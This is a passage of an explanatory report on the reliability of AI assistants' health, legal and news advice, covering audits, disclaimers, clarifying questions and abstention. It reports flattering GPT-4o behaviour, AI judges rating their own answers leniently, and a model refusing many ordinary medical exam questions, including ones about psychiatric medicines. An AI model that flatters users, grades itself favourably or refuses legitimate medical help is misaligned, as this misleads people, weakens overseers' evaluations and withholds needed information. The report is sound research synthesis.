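Broadcasters have a similar mix of expertise and self-interest. They know what their own articles say, so they have a reliable reference for checking answers, and they lose readers when an AI summary replaces a visit to their site. EBU (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers about the news. The most common serious fault was missing or misleading sources, in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from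 51% in an earlier BBC test.

Other tests of news answers show how much depends on the questions:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. It used ten claims that were circulating online.
- In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.
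- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, used 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries in search results called for more caution.

These results don't show steady progress between January and August, and it would be wrong to average them. NewsGuard's audit is more useful for tracking change because NewsGuard repeats it every quarter.

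### Developers and governments

Developers have much better access than any of these testers. They know which version is running, can easily ask a question thousands of times, and can see what people type. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations based on situations that 262 doctors described, is far larger than Mount Sinai's tests and includes emergency referrals. But a company that sells the product also decides which results to publish and when the product is good enough to launch, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

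Regulators could require tests without running them, and the FDA's discussion paper would leave most of the testing to manufacturers. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models themselves, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. These bodies have focused on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they could easily miss a wrong dosing interval.

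The Mount Sinai researchers suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before launch, as medical devices do. At a minimum, they want companies to show that their tools handle emergencies safely before releasing them widely. An outside laboratory could run this test at the developer's expense, provided the developer could not choose the questions or suppress the results.

### What outsiders still cannot get

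OpenAI says the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health does not reflect how people use the product. OpenAI has the best evidence on that point in its own records. When the journal's editors asked for data on actual use, the researchers replied that none were available. Other researchers have had to use substitutes, such as Reddit posts, patients' diaries or an assistant built for the experiment.

OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Medical Economics. Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI counted these users or find out what ChatGPT replied.

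Opening the logs to researchers would seriously reduce users' privacy. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, and even with names deleted, a town, a job and a rare disease may together identify someone. A developer could run the researchers' analysis itself and release only the totals, but then everyone would have to trust the developer's work. Approved researchers could study a sample inside a secure system that prevents them from copying conversations. Users could also donate their own chats, though those who do may not be typical, and their chats may mention relatives who never agreed to be included. For most safety questions, a small sample under strict controls would probably be enough.

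Testers also aren't reliably told when an assistant changes. Xiao and colleagues could see only the model's name, not its exact version or system prompt, so they could not tell whether an answer had changed by chance or because of an update. Mount Sinai tested the assistant on textbook emergencies more than two weeks after the main test, possibly on a different version. A public log of dated version numbers would help considerably without exposing anyone's conversations.

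Some existing laws require limited data access or incident reporting. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of those services. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities, and serious harm to one person's health can qualify. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also requires incident reports from large developers, but it is aimed at catastrophes and would not cover a case in which a child received too much fever medicine.

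American rules on medical devices come closer to what users need. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the FDA publishes many of these reports. That duty would apply to an assistant only if the FDA treated it as a device. Even then, someone would have to connect the injury with the assistant's answer. If the feverish child arrived at hospital drowsy, a doctor might make that connection only by asking the parent where "every four hours" had come from.

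## Do disclosures, disclaimers and warnings protect people?

A notice is one of the cheapest safeguards a company can offer. The pharmacy chain could add "AI can make mistakes" to its app in an afternoon, without finding out how often the app gives the wrong dosing interval. Whether the notice helps depends on what the parent does after reading it, and several experiments have tested how people respond to such notices.

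### Four different messages

People tend to call all of these notices disclaimers, but they have different purposes.

| Message | What it is meant to change | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | What the user believes is answering | EU law in many cases; Anthropic's policy for businesses that pass on high-risk advice |
| "This may be wrong" | How far the user trusts answers in general | Usually the company's own choice |
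| "See a professional" | Where the user goes next | Usually the company's own choice |
| "Check this interval against the leaflet" | Whether the user checks one particular claim | Usually the company's own choice |

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required businesses to tell users when they are talking to an AI. Businesses could easily have missed this, because the AI Omnibus regulation had just postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that Article 50 covers products that talk to users whether or not they count as high-risk.

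Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* divides the article into four obligations, on interactive AI, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes. Under the rule on interactive AI, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from context. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives a customer service chatbot as an example. AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can read but a parent would not see. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking duty.

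If the pharmacy chain operated in the EU, Article 50 would require it to make clear that an AI was answering, but not that the answer might be wrong. The exception for obvious cases may well apply to ChatGPT, since someone who opens it presumably knows that it is an AI.

### Labels that change opinions but not decisions

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Participants saw one of four versions of the chat window, chosen at random:

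- no label
- a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two longer warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their opinion of its objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings barely changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, and didn't make them more inclined to apologise or make amends.

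The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. For the longer warnings, the margin of error includes a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, which is as large as the change in trust. Participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the plain label. A customer who thinks a human agent called Emma is answering might react quite differently to it.

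General warnings about mistakes have a similar record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviewed the research and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. In one randomised trial in the review, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another study, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular AI-generated false claims. The "Sponsored" label in the e-book experiment failed in much the same way.

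However, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health care professional. The paper suggests that the type of disclaimer may matter, since a warning can be as vague as "AI can make mistakes" or refer to the urgency of the case.

A disclaimer might even increase trust by making the system look honest. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study from August, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short advice texts. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence, but the evidence for this effect is limited to open comments like that one. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them, though this measure is doubtful because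 people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average. Ibrahim's much larger experiment found that explicit warnings lower trust.

### More caution, but not much better judgement

A useful warning would make people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested this directly with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. They also assigned each person to one of four versions:

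- **Plain advice**, with a recommended answer and an explanation.
- **A standing disclaimer** under every answer, which began "Remember to verify this information".
- **Highlighting** in red or pink of the words the model had been least certain about when it generated them.
- **An implied answer**, where the model argued for an option without naming it.

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own.

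| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Standing disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed bad advice as readily as good. Highlighting and implied answers clearly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow less of the good advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

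The same people also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In that task, none of the three methods significantly improved the ratio. In the implied version, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards a bad estimate fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards a good one also fell, from 91% to 67%. If the parent reacted this way, they would be less likely to accept "every four hours" from the assistant, but also less likely to accept "every six hours".

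The disclaimer's success with the logic questions is surprising, given how badly general warnings do elsewhere. It may be due to chance, since Bo and colleagues compared these ratios 12 times across the two tasks, and one result of that strength could easily turn up among them. Participants had also worked out their own answer before they saw the advice, which many users never do. The disclaimer urged them to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to use outside sources, so it could only make them think again. A parent with the leaflet to hand could also check the advice against it.

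Highlighting can also mislead, because a model may assign a low probability to a word when several synonyms would fit, and a high probability to a false number. The colours in this experiment therefore did not mark doubtful claims, and participants who saw them rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

### Sources, contradictions and a friendly tone

Citations give people a way to check a chatbot's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people saw a chatbot's answers to hard factual questions with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. When the chatbot was wrong, 78.2% of people agreed with an answer that had neither. An explanation alone raised this to 82.8%, sources alone lowered it to 68.2%, and with both it was 76.9%.

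Assistants usually explain their answers, so the practical benefit of adding sources is the drop from 82.8% to 76.9%, a modest but worthwhile gain of about six percentage points. One reason the gain is modest is that 189 of the 308 people never opened the sources. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful, and most of them still got the answer wrong. The study also used real and relevant sources, whereas the broadcasters' test found serious sourcing problems in almost a third of news answers.

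Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers like this 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so something else about those questions may have contributed. But a contradiction is one of the few faults that a lay user can find without knowing the subject. If the assistant had written "150 mg every four hours, up to 600 mg a day", the parent could have worked out that six doses a day come to 900 mg.

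If people rarely click on sources, a developer can put the evidence on the same screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two documents available in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. In pilot sessions, people often focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to prevent this. People can still misjudge evidence they find useful, and a medicine leaflet may be harder to read than a news article.

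A friendly tone can work against these aids. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One version was neutral, and the other began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. People could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, but warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the answers. Warmth may also have increased agreement with right answers by a similar amount, though that result narrowly missed significance. So warmth perhaps makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

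Whether participants checked answers seemed to depend mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open them. The people who follow a notice to check may therefore mostly be those who would have checked anyway. Consulting another AI tool predicted more right answers, but visiting ordinary websites did not, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results are misleading.

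### How medical disclaimers became rare

Many AI models have largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 questions based on patients' internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. They checked whether each answer explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers that did fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

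The decline was probably less smooth than these figures suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and much of the 2024 figure seems to come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. The paper also reports a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but this is hard to reconcile with the rates it gives for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, which range from 26% to 69%. Still, the other three models hardly ever gave a disclaimer with either kind of question. Even in 2022, questions about medication safety, like the parent's, got a disclaimer only 0.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% for questions about mental health.

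Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, and they used the models' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent line under the chat box. Other studies have found many more disclaimers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about back pain, 82.8% of answers to written questions included a disclaimer, but only 28% of answers about images did. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 60% to 97% of answers about children's hip X-rays, depending on the model. One disclaimer it gives as an example combines a statement about the AI's limits with an instruction to have a medical team review the X-ray, so differences in what each study counted may explain some of the gap.

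A larger and more recent study suggests that models' caution also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, worded as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. Many models replied to clinicians as if in a professional consultation but gave lay users hedged, simplified advice. The researchers also wrote the clinicians' versions in clinical shorthand, so the models may have been reacting partly to the writing style.

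Advice to see a professional at least gives the reader something to do, but if nearly every answer includes it, it cannot help someone decide between calling an ambulance and booking a routine appointment. It is also little use to someone who cannot get an appointment. The advice is more useful when it varies with urgency. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns* found that all the models it tested responded to highly urgent questions almost exclusively with explicit or urgent referrals.

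### What a general disclaimer does for the company

A general disclaimer suits a company because it covers every answer. The pharmacy chain does not have to know which intervals are wrong, and it can later show that every parent had the warning on screen. Courts do not always accept this as a defence, but the disclaimer costs almost nothing to include. Because the warning appears under every answer, though, it gives the parent no more reason to doubt a wrong interval than a right one. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* argues that medical disclaimers may be needed to limit companies' liability, but that inconsistent or arbitrary ones are unlikely to improve anyone's health.

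Suppose again that one answer in 500 is dangerous, so 10,000 answers include 20 dangerous ones. A reader who obeyed a general warning would have to check 500 answers for each dangerous one she found. If the assistant instead attached a warning to only 500 of the 10,000 answers, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones, she would check about 31 for each dangerous one. That is much more manageable, but she might trust the four unmarked dangerous answers more because they had no warning.

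The warnings would have to appear on the answers that need them, which is difficult. The chatbots in the psychiatric test rated their confidence as high almost every time, so those ratings would be a poor way to decide when to show a warning. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined whether disclaimers appeared more often in eye cases where more of the answers were potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation. It would be simpler to attach a specific warning to every answer of a risky kind, such as any that gives a dose.

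A good reply to much of this criticism is that people are owed honest notice whether or not it changes what they do. The law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* describes the purpose of Article 50 as preventing deception and enabling people to make informed decisions. If a company lets a man believe he is confiding in a human adviser, it has deceived him, even if the advice is good and he would have followed it anyway. Doctors likewise tell patients about rare side effects even though most will still take the medicine. On this view, Ibrahim's result is no reason to drop the plain AI label.

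That seems right, but it justifies the notice as honesty, not as a safety measure. The chain would still have to get its dosing answers right. Honesty may also require more than a standard sentence. If the chain knows its app often gets dosing intervals wrong, "AI can make mistakes" is true but leaves out what the parent most needs to know.

### Which notices to use

The evidence supports notices that point to a particular risk and make it easy to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. The pharmacy chain might show a line beside each dose: "Check the number of hours between doses. This app sometimes gets it wrong." Advice to call a pharmacist or doctor should include the reason and how soon to call. The chain should still tell anyone who might not realise it that the app is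 an AI, but it should not rely on that statement, or on a general warning about mistakes, to prevent a wrong dose.

The chain could also show the relevant line of the official leaflet next to the answer, so the parent doesn't have to click a link. A parent would not need medical training to notice that the interval in the answer differs from the one in the leaflet. None of these experiments tested such a display with people asking about their own family's medicine, so the chain should try it with parents before relying on it.

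## How should an assistant answer someone who cannot judge the answer?

Showing the leaflet's dosing line beside the answer would reveal the wrong interval, but not the cold syrup. Somebody has to ask about that, as the pharmacist in the dosing example did before she looked anything up. A developer can train a model to ask first, or a deployer can include that instruction in the system prompt.

A careful reply to the parent might include five things:

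- a question about what else the child has taken today
- a statement of what the answer depends on, such as the strength printed on the bottle
- an admission, if the app has no reliable source for the interval, that it does not know
- the signs that mean the child needs urgent care, such as being hard to wake
- a way to reach a pharmacist who is open now

None of these relies on the parent to notice that four hours is too short.

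### Asking for missing facts

By default, assistants seldom ask clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people ask two Google chatbots their own health questions. Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash included a clarifying question in 8.0% of its first replies, compared with 87.7% for a version the researchers had trained to seek context.

Developers can start with a written instruction. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, includes one for cases where missing information could change the answer. The model should "identify it and ask focused questions when needed", and give whatever guidance it can under stated assumptions. The developers trained the model on answers written under this instruction. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists possible diagnoses and then looks for the questions that would best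 separate them. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a separate program that asks the user a few targeted questions and passes the answers to the chatbot. A deployer could presumably add this program without retraining the model.

Such questions matter in law as much as in medicine. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 16 Chinese students the facts of real civil cases for two minutes each, then had them write to a legal assistant from memory. Each case had two essential facts. The eight students without legal training wrote messages nearly as long as those of the eight law students, but omitted at least one essential fact in 44% of them, compared with 21% for the law students.

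The researchers gave the incomplete messages to three models. GPT-5.4 flagged the information as inadequate in 7.3% of cases. In 41.3% it simply predicted the verdict, and in 19.7% it gave general advice that ignored the gap. In the remaining 31.7% it gave general advice that covered the different possibilities, which can be useful to a lay person. GPT-5.4 therefore dealt with the gap in some way in about 39% of cases, compared with about 41% for GLM-5 and about 32% for Kimi K2.5.

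In one case, a farmer took a neighbour's sheep after her flock ate his crops. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. The neighbour then carried off 500 bundles of his cornstalks. The farmer asked Kimi K2.5 whether he could sue, and it told him he "absolutely" could and wished him luck. It didn't ask what the document said, though he might have agreed in it to give up the cornstalks.

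Zhang and colleagues then tested newer models on 432 cases and told them to ask when essential facts were missing. Another language model simulated the client. The table shows how closely the models' predictions matched the real verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Confusing a claim that succeeded with one that failed counts four times as much as missing the verdict by one step.

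| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Asks its own questions, up to three rounds | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| After questions that miss the essential facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| After questions that find them | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Has the full facts from the start | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

When Claude Opus 5 asked its own questions, it closed about 40% of the gap between answering at once and answering with all the facts. But every model did worse after irrelevant questions than it did without asking any. The researchers constructed those conversations for the test, so the loss may be smaller in practice. Still, an assistant that asks three irrelevant questions looks thorough to a lay user, who can't tell that they are irrelevant. Even when required to ask something, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a useful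 question within two rounds in about a quarter of cases.

Models also stop asking too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) measures how incomplete a problem is by *k*, the smallest number of missing facts that would together settle the answer, whatever those facts turned out to be. In logic puzzles with *k* = 2, models underestimated *k* about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the true *k* only slightly improved their ability to pick the right facts to ask about.

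The study's medical problems came from diagnostic decision trees, where one finding determines which question matters next. Models that asked questions in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers, even when they eventually collected all the facts. A model that started with a bad question was only slightly less likely to get the facts it needed, provided it kept asking. On the logic problems, the models answered correctly once they had all the missing facts, so their weakness there was in asking for them. The main models tested were GPT-5 and others of its generation, so current models may well do better.

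Users also have to notice the assistant's questions. In an early round of the Google study, only one of ten people directly answered the chatbot's questions, which were often buried in long replies, and one participant took them for "rhetorical questions". For the 130-person test, the researchers put the questions in the main column and the answer so far in a separate panel. The test did not measure whether people made better decisions, but with this layout they found the context-seeking version more helpful and better tailored to them. They were neutral about which chatbot they would choose next time.

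### One tenancy question, answered twice

The value of a good question is easiest to see when the rules are known, so this example uses an invented country. A landlord there must give a tenant 60 days' written notice, and even then only a court can make the tenant leave. A lodger, who rents a room in the landlord's home, is entitled to 30 days, after which the landlord may change the locks.

On 3 March, a woman types that her landlord has sent her a letter telling her to move out by 31 March, and asks whether he can do that. An assistant that answers at once says he can't, because landlords must give 60 days' notice and go to court. It tells her that she can stay and write back that the letter is invalid. The assistant states the law on tenants correctly but assumes, without saying so, that she is a tenant.

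Suppose the assistant instead asks whether the landlord lives in the same home and when the letter arrived. She says that he has the other bedroom and that the letter came on 24 February. That is 35 days before she has to leave, so the notice is long enough. The assistant now advises her to look for somewhere else this week, to ask the landlord in writing for more time and the return of her deposit, and to call a housing charity if she might have nowhere to go. If she had followed the quick answer, she could have been locked out on 1 April.

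Other replies to the same two questions lead elsewhere:

| Where the landlord lives | Letter arrived | Notice given | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same home | 24 February | 35 days, needs 30 | Plan to leave by 31 March |
| Same home | 2 March | 29 days, needs 30 | The notice is one day short; ask for a new date, but start looking |
| Elsewhere | 24 February | 35 days, needs 60 | Stay, and reply that the notice is too short |
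| Elsewhere | 15 January | 75 days, needs 60 | The notice is long enough, but he still needs a court order; get help before a hearing |

The quick answer happens to be right in the third row. A tester who tried only that case would give the assistant full marks.

### Saying what the answer depends on

The assistant could also have put both alternatives in its first reply: if he lives with you, 30 days; if not, 60 days and a court order. This would have saved the woman a round of questions and given her something useful even if she then closed the app. It works well when the answer depends on one or two plain facts that she can check herself. With five yes-or-no facts, there would be 32 combinations, and she would have to find her own among them.

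OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, covers both approaches. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October version that its public models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Models often fail to match their caution to the question. *InsufficiencyBench* tests this with 202 questions on American law, 144 of which lack a fact that matters. Practising attorneys marked what was missing. Half of the ten leading models identified no more than about 44% of the missing facts. Some models hedged whether or not anything was missing, while others assumed the missing fact and answered without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly. If every reply to a tenancy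 question begins with "it depends", a user can't tell from that phrase whether her own answer really depends on a fact she left out.

A model can also build its answer on a user's factual mistake. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several messages, found that models may start from a client's misunderstanding and present it as a professional conclusion. The models also did worse with the clients who most needed guidance. If the woman had written "I'm a tenant", an agreeable assistant would have had even less reason to ask about the other bedroom.

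Long reports with citations have the same problem, but it is harder to spot. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or the precise technical term from research questions, then gave the questions to AI agents that search the web and write reports. The citations were about as accurate as with the full questions, but the reports met the users' needs less well. The agents often filled the gaps with their own assumptions, even when they had recognised that something was missing. Checking every source would not reveal this fault, because the agent had researched a different question from the one the user meant.

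### Declining to guess

Sometimes asking the user a question won't help, because the model lacks the knowledge or no good answer exists. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested the second case by deleting the right option from multiple-choice medical questions. Five models could abstain but chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. An instruction that encouraged abstention reduced this to 48%. For four of the models, accuracy on questions that still had a right answer fell by only about one percentage point. The fifth, Grok 3, improved the most but lost much more accuracy.

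*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) also deleted right answers, but added an option that read "None of the other answers is correct". Four newer models chose a wrong option in only 6% to 18% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 chose a wrong option in 81% of cases in the Stanford test by Handler and colleagues, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18% of cases in Afrasyab's. The newer version is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Models may be much more likely to pick "none of these" from a list than to say it unprompted, and a parent who types "how much can I give her" doesn't provide a list.

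Afrasyab's main test was closer to ordinary use. It took 50 medical conversations, cut off the second half of the user's last message and checked whether the model acknowledged the gap or gave a confident answer anyway. Free-text answers have no answer key, so researchers often use a language model to judge them. When GPT-5.5 was the judge, it rated 14% of its own answers overconfident, the second-lowest rate. When models from the three other companies were the judges, that figure rose to 30%, and GPT-5.5 fell to third place. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate either way, at 6% and 8%.

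GPT-5.5's favourable ratings of its own work at least partly reflect general leniency, because it was also the most lenient judge of other models' work. After adjusting for that leniency, Afrasyab estimated a self-preference of about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5, which could be due to chance in a sample this small. Across all four companies together, the self-preference was barely statistically significant.

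Two independent clinicians then read 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician found appropriate caution in 52% of the answers and the other in 70%, while the four AI judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the answers that all four AI judges had approved. Such automatic scores therefore probably make assistants look safer than many doctors would consider them. The test was rough, since most of the audited messages broke off mid-word and some were requests to rewrite a text, where missing medical facts hardly matter.

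Users give developers little encouragement to train models to abstain. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, invented ones and, for most participants, refusals. People liked the correct answers best and preferred the invented ones to refusals, even though they rated the invented ones as less accurate. A short explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable, but it did not help when refusals were frequent. People also did not trust a system's other answers more when it sometimes refused.

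The raters did not actually have a child with a fever, and might have liked an invented answer less if they had. But if a company trains its model on ratings like theirs, it will teach the model to guess. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings similarly helped make one version of GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Urgent signs and a way to reach someone

Assistants are considerably better at noticing signs of danger than at noticing missing information. Handler and colleagues also tested five models on realistic health questions that lacked important details. The models gave an inappropriately direct answer in 5% to 36% of cases when the question contained signs of an emergency, and in 73% to 96% when it seemed harmless. Here too, AI judges scored the answers, and a general reply to a question that seems harmless may do no damage. But the parent's message about a dose seems harmless, and so might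 a message about a headache that doesn't mention how suddenly it began.

A general safety instruction helped most with the urgent questions. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 12.3% to 4.5%, and Grok 3's from 19.6% to 6.1%. The instruction did not make the models noticeably more evasive when they had all the facts they needed. It takes almost no effort to add, so deployers have little excuse for leaving it out, but Handler and colleagues warn against relying on it as the main protection.

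An assistant can follow the user's wording despite danger signs in the message. One test message described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 went along with the plan with or without the safety instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The message sounded like a hospital doctor's, but a parent who asks how to manage stomach pain at home until Monday also signals what kind of answer they want.

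A specific list of warning signs should be more useful to a lay user than a judgement about how urgent the case is, because the user can still apply the list if the situation changes. For example, a child who seems fine at nine in the evening may be hard to wake at midnight, when the parent is no longer using the assistant.

The last step is to hand the user over to a person, and assistants tend to do this in a few stock words. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, people's reactions depended on whether they could get care. One participant later felt that ChatGPT "did the right thing" by sending them to get help. Others found the standard suggestions patronising, and one pointed out that advice to take a walk ignores people whose disability prevents it. Clinicians in the study worried that a user might experience the referral as abandonment.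 (Crises need stronger measures than a referral.)

The pharmacy chain could do this much better than a general-purpose assistant, since it employs pharmacists. A button could call one and, with the parent's permission, pass on the child's weight, the medicine and the conversation so far, so the parent would not have to remember which details matter. A developer without such staff can at least name a service that exists where the user lives and is open at that hour. It also has to check the phone number, since one model in the Oxford trial gave a participant a number for the wrong country.

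### Should tailored advice require a licence?

The woman with the tenancy question wants to know what she should do by 31 March, and she could not learn that from a general account of housing law. Some people would let only licensed professionals give that kind of answer. Mowshowitz's list of Model Spec rules includes one such rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", although companies that build on OpenAI's models can change it.

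There are reasons to require a licence for tailored advice. A licensed adviser can be held responsible for the advice and knows which facts to ask for, which the models in these tests were weak at. Tailored advice is also more persuasive than general information, so people are more likely to act on a mistake in it. But it is hard to draw a line between the two. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024) reports workshops in which 20 legal experts considered realistic questions from the public. Their view of a suitable reply depended on who was asking, the nature of the question, what the AI could do and the wider effects on society. A ban on tailored advice would take only some of these factors into account.

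People who oppose such a rule point out that many users have no professional to ask or can't afford one. If the assistant refuses, these users will guess or ask someone who knows even less.

Whether refusing does more harm than answering depends on how many users have no access to a professional and how much the assistant helps, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose people make the right decision 60% of the time alone, 80% with an assistant and 95% with a professional. If the assistant answers everyone, 20 people in 100 make the wrong decision. If it refuses everyone, and everyone who can see a professional does, then 40% of the people without access and 5% of the rest make the wrong decision. Refusal does more harm once more than 43% of users have no access. If people make the right decision 90% of the time with the assistant, that threshold drops to 14%.

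The result therefore depends heavily on how much the assistant helps. If it helped people choose a level of care as little as the assistants in the Oxford trial did, people without a doctor would gain almost nothing from an answer. A current assistant that asked good questions might do much better. The calculation also favors refusal by assuming that everyone with access to a professional would go to one, when many would put it off. It also leaves out the option of giving an answer and a referral together.

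AI models now rarely refuse outright to discuss mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Eighteen refused none, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and Claude Opus 5 refused ten. But several of Opus 5's refusals were about psychiatric medicines, where a person might badly need an answer.

Refusals can be far more common in other settings, even with the same model. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight medical and biological tests. It refused questions on basic physiology and nearly all the inherited metabolic disease cases in one set. The researchers could not determine what triggered the refusals. These were exam questions and case descriptions, so they don't show how often the model would refuse a worried parent, but a family with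 a rare metabolic disease has reason to be concerned.

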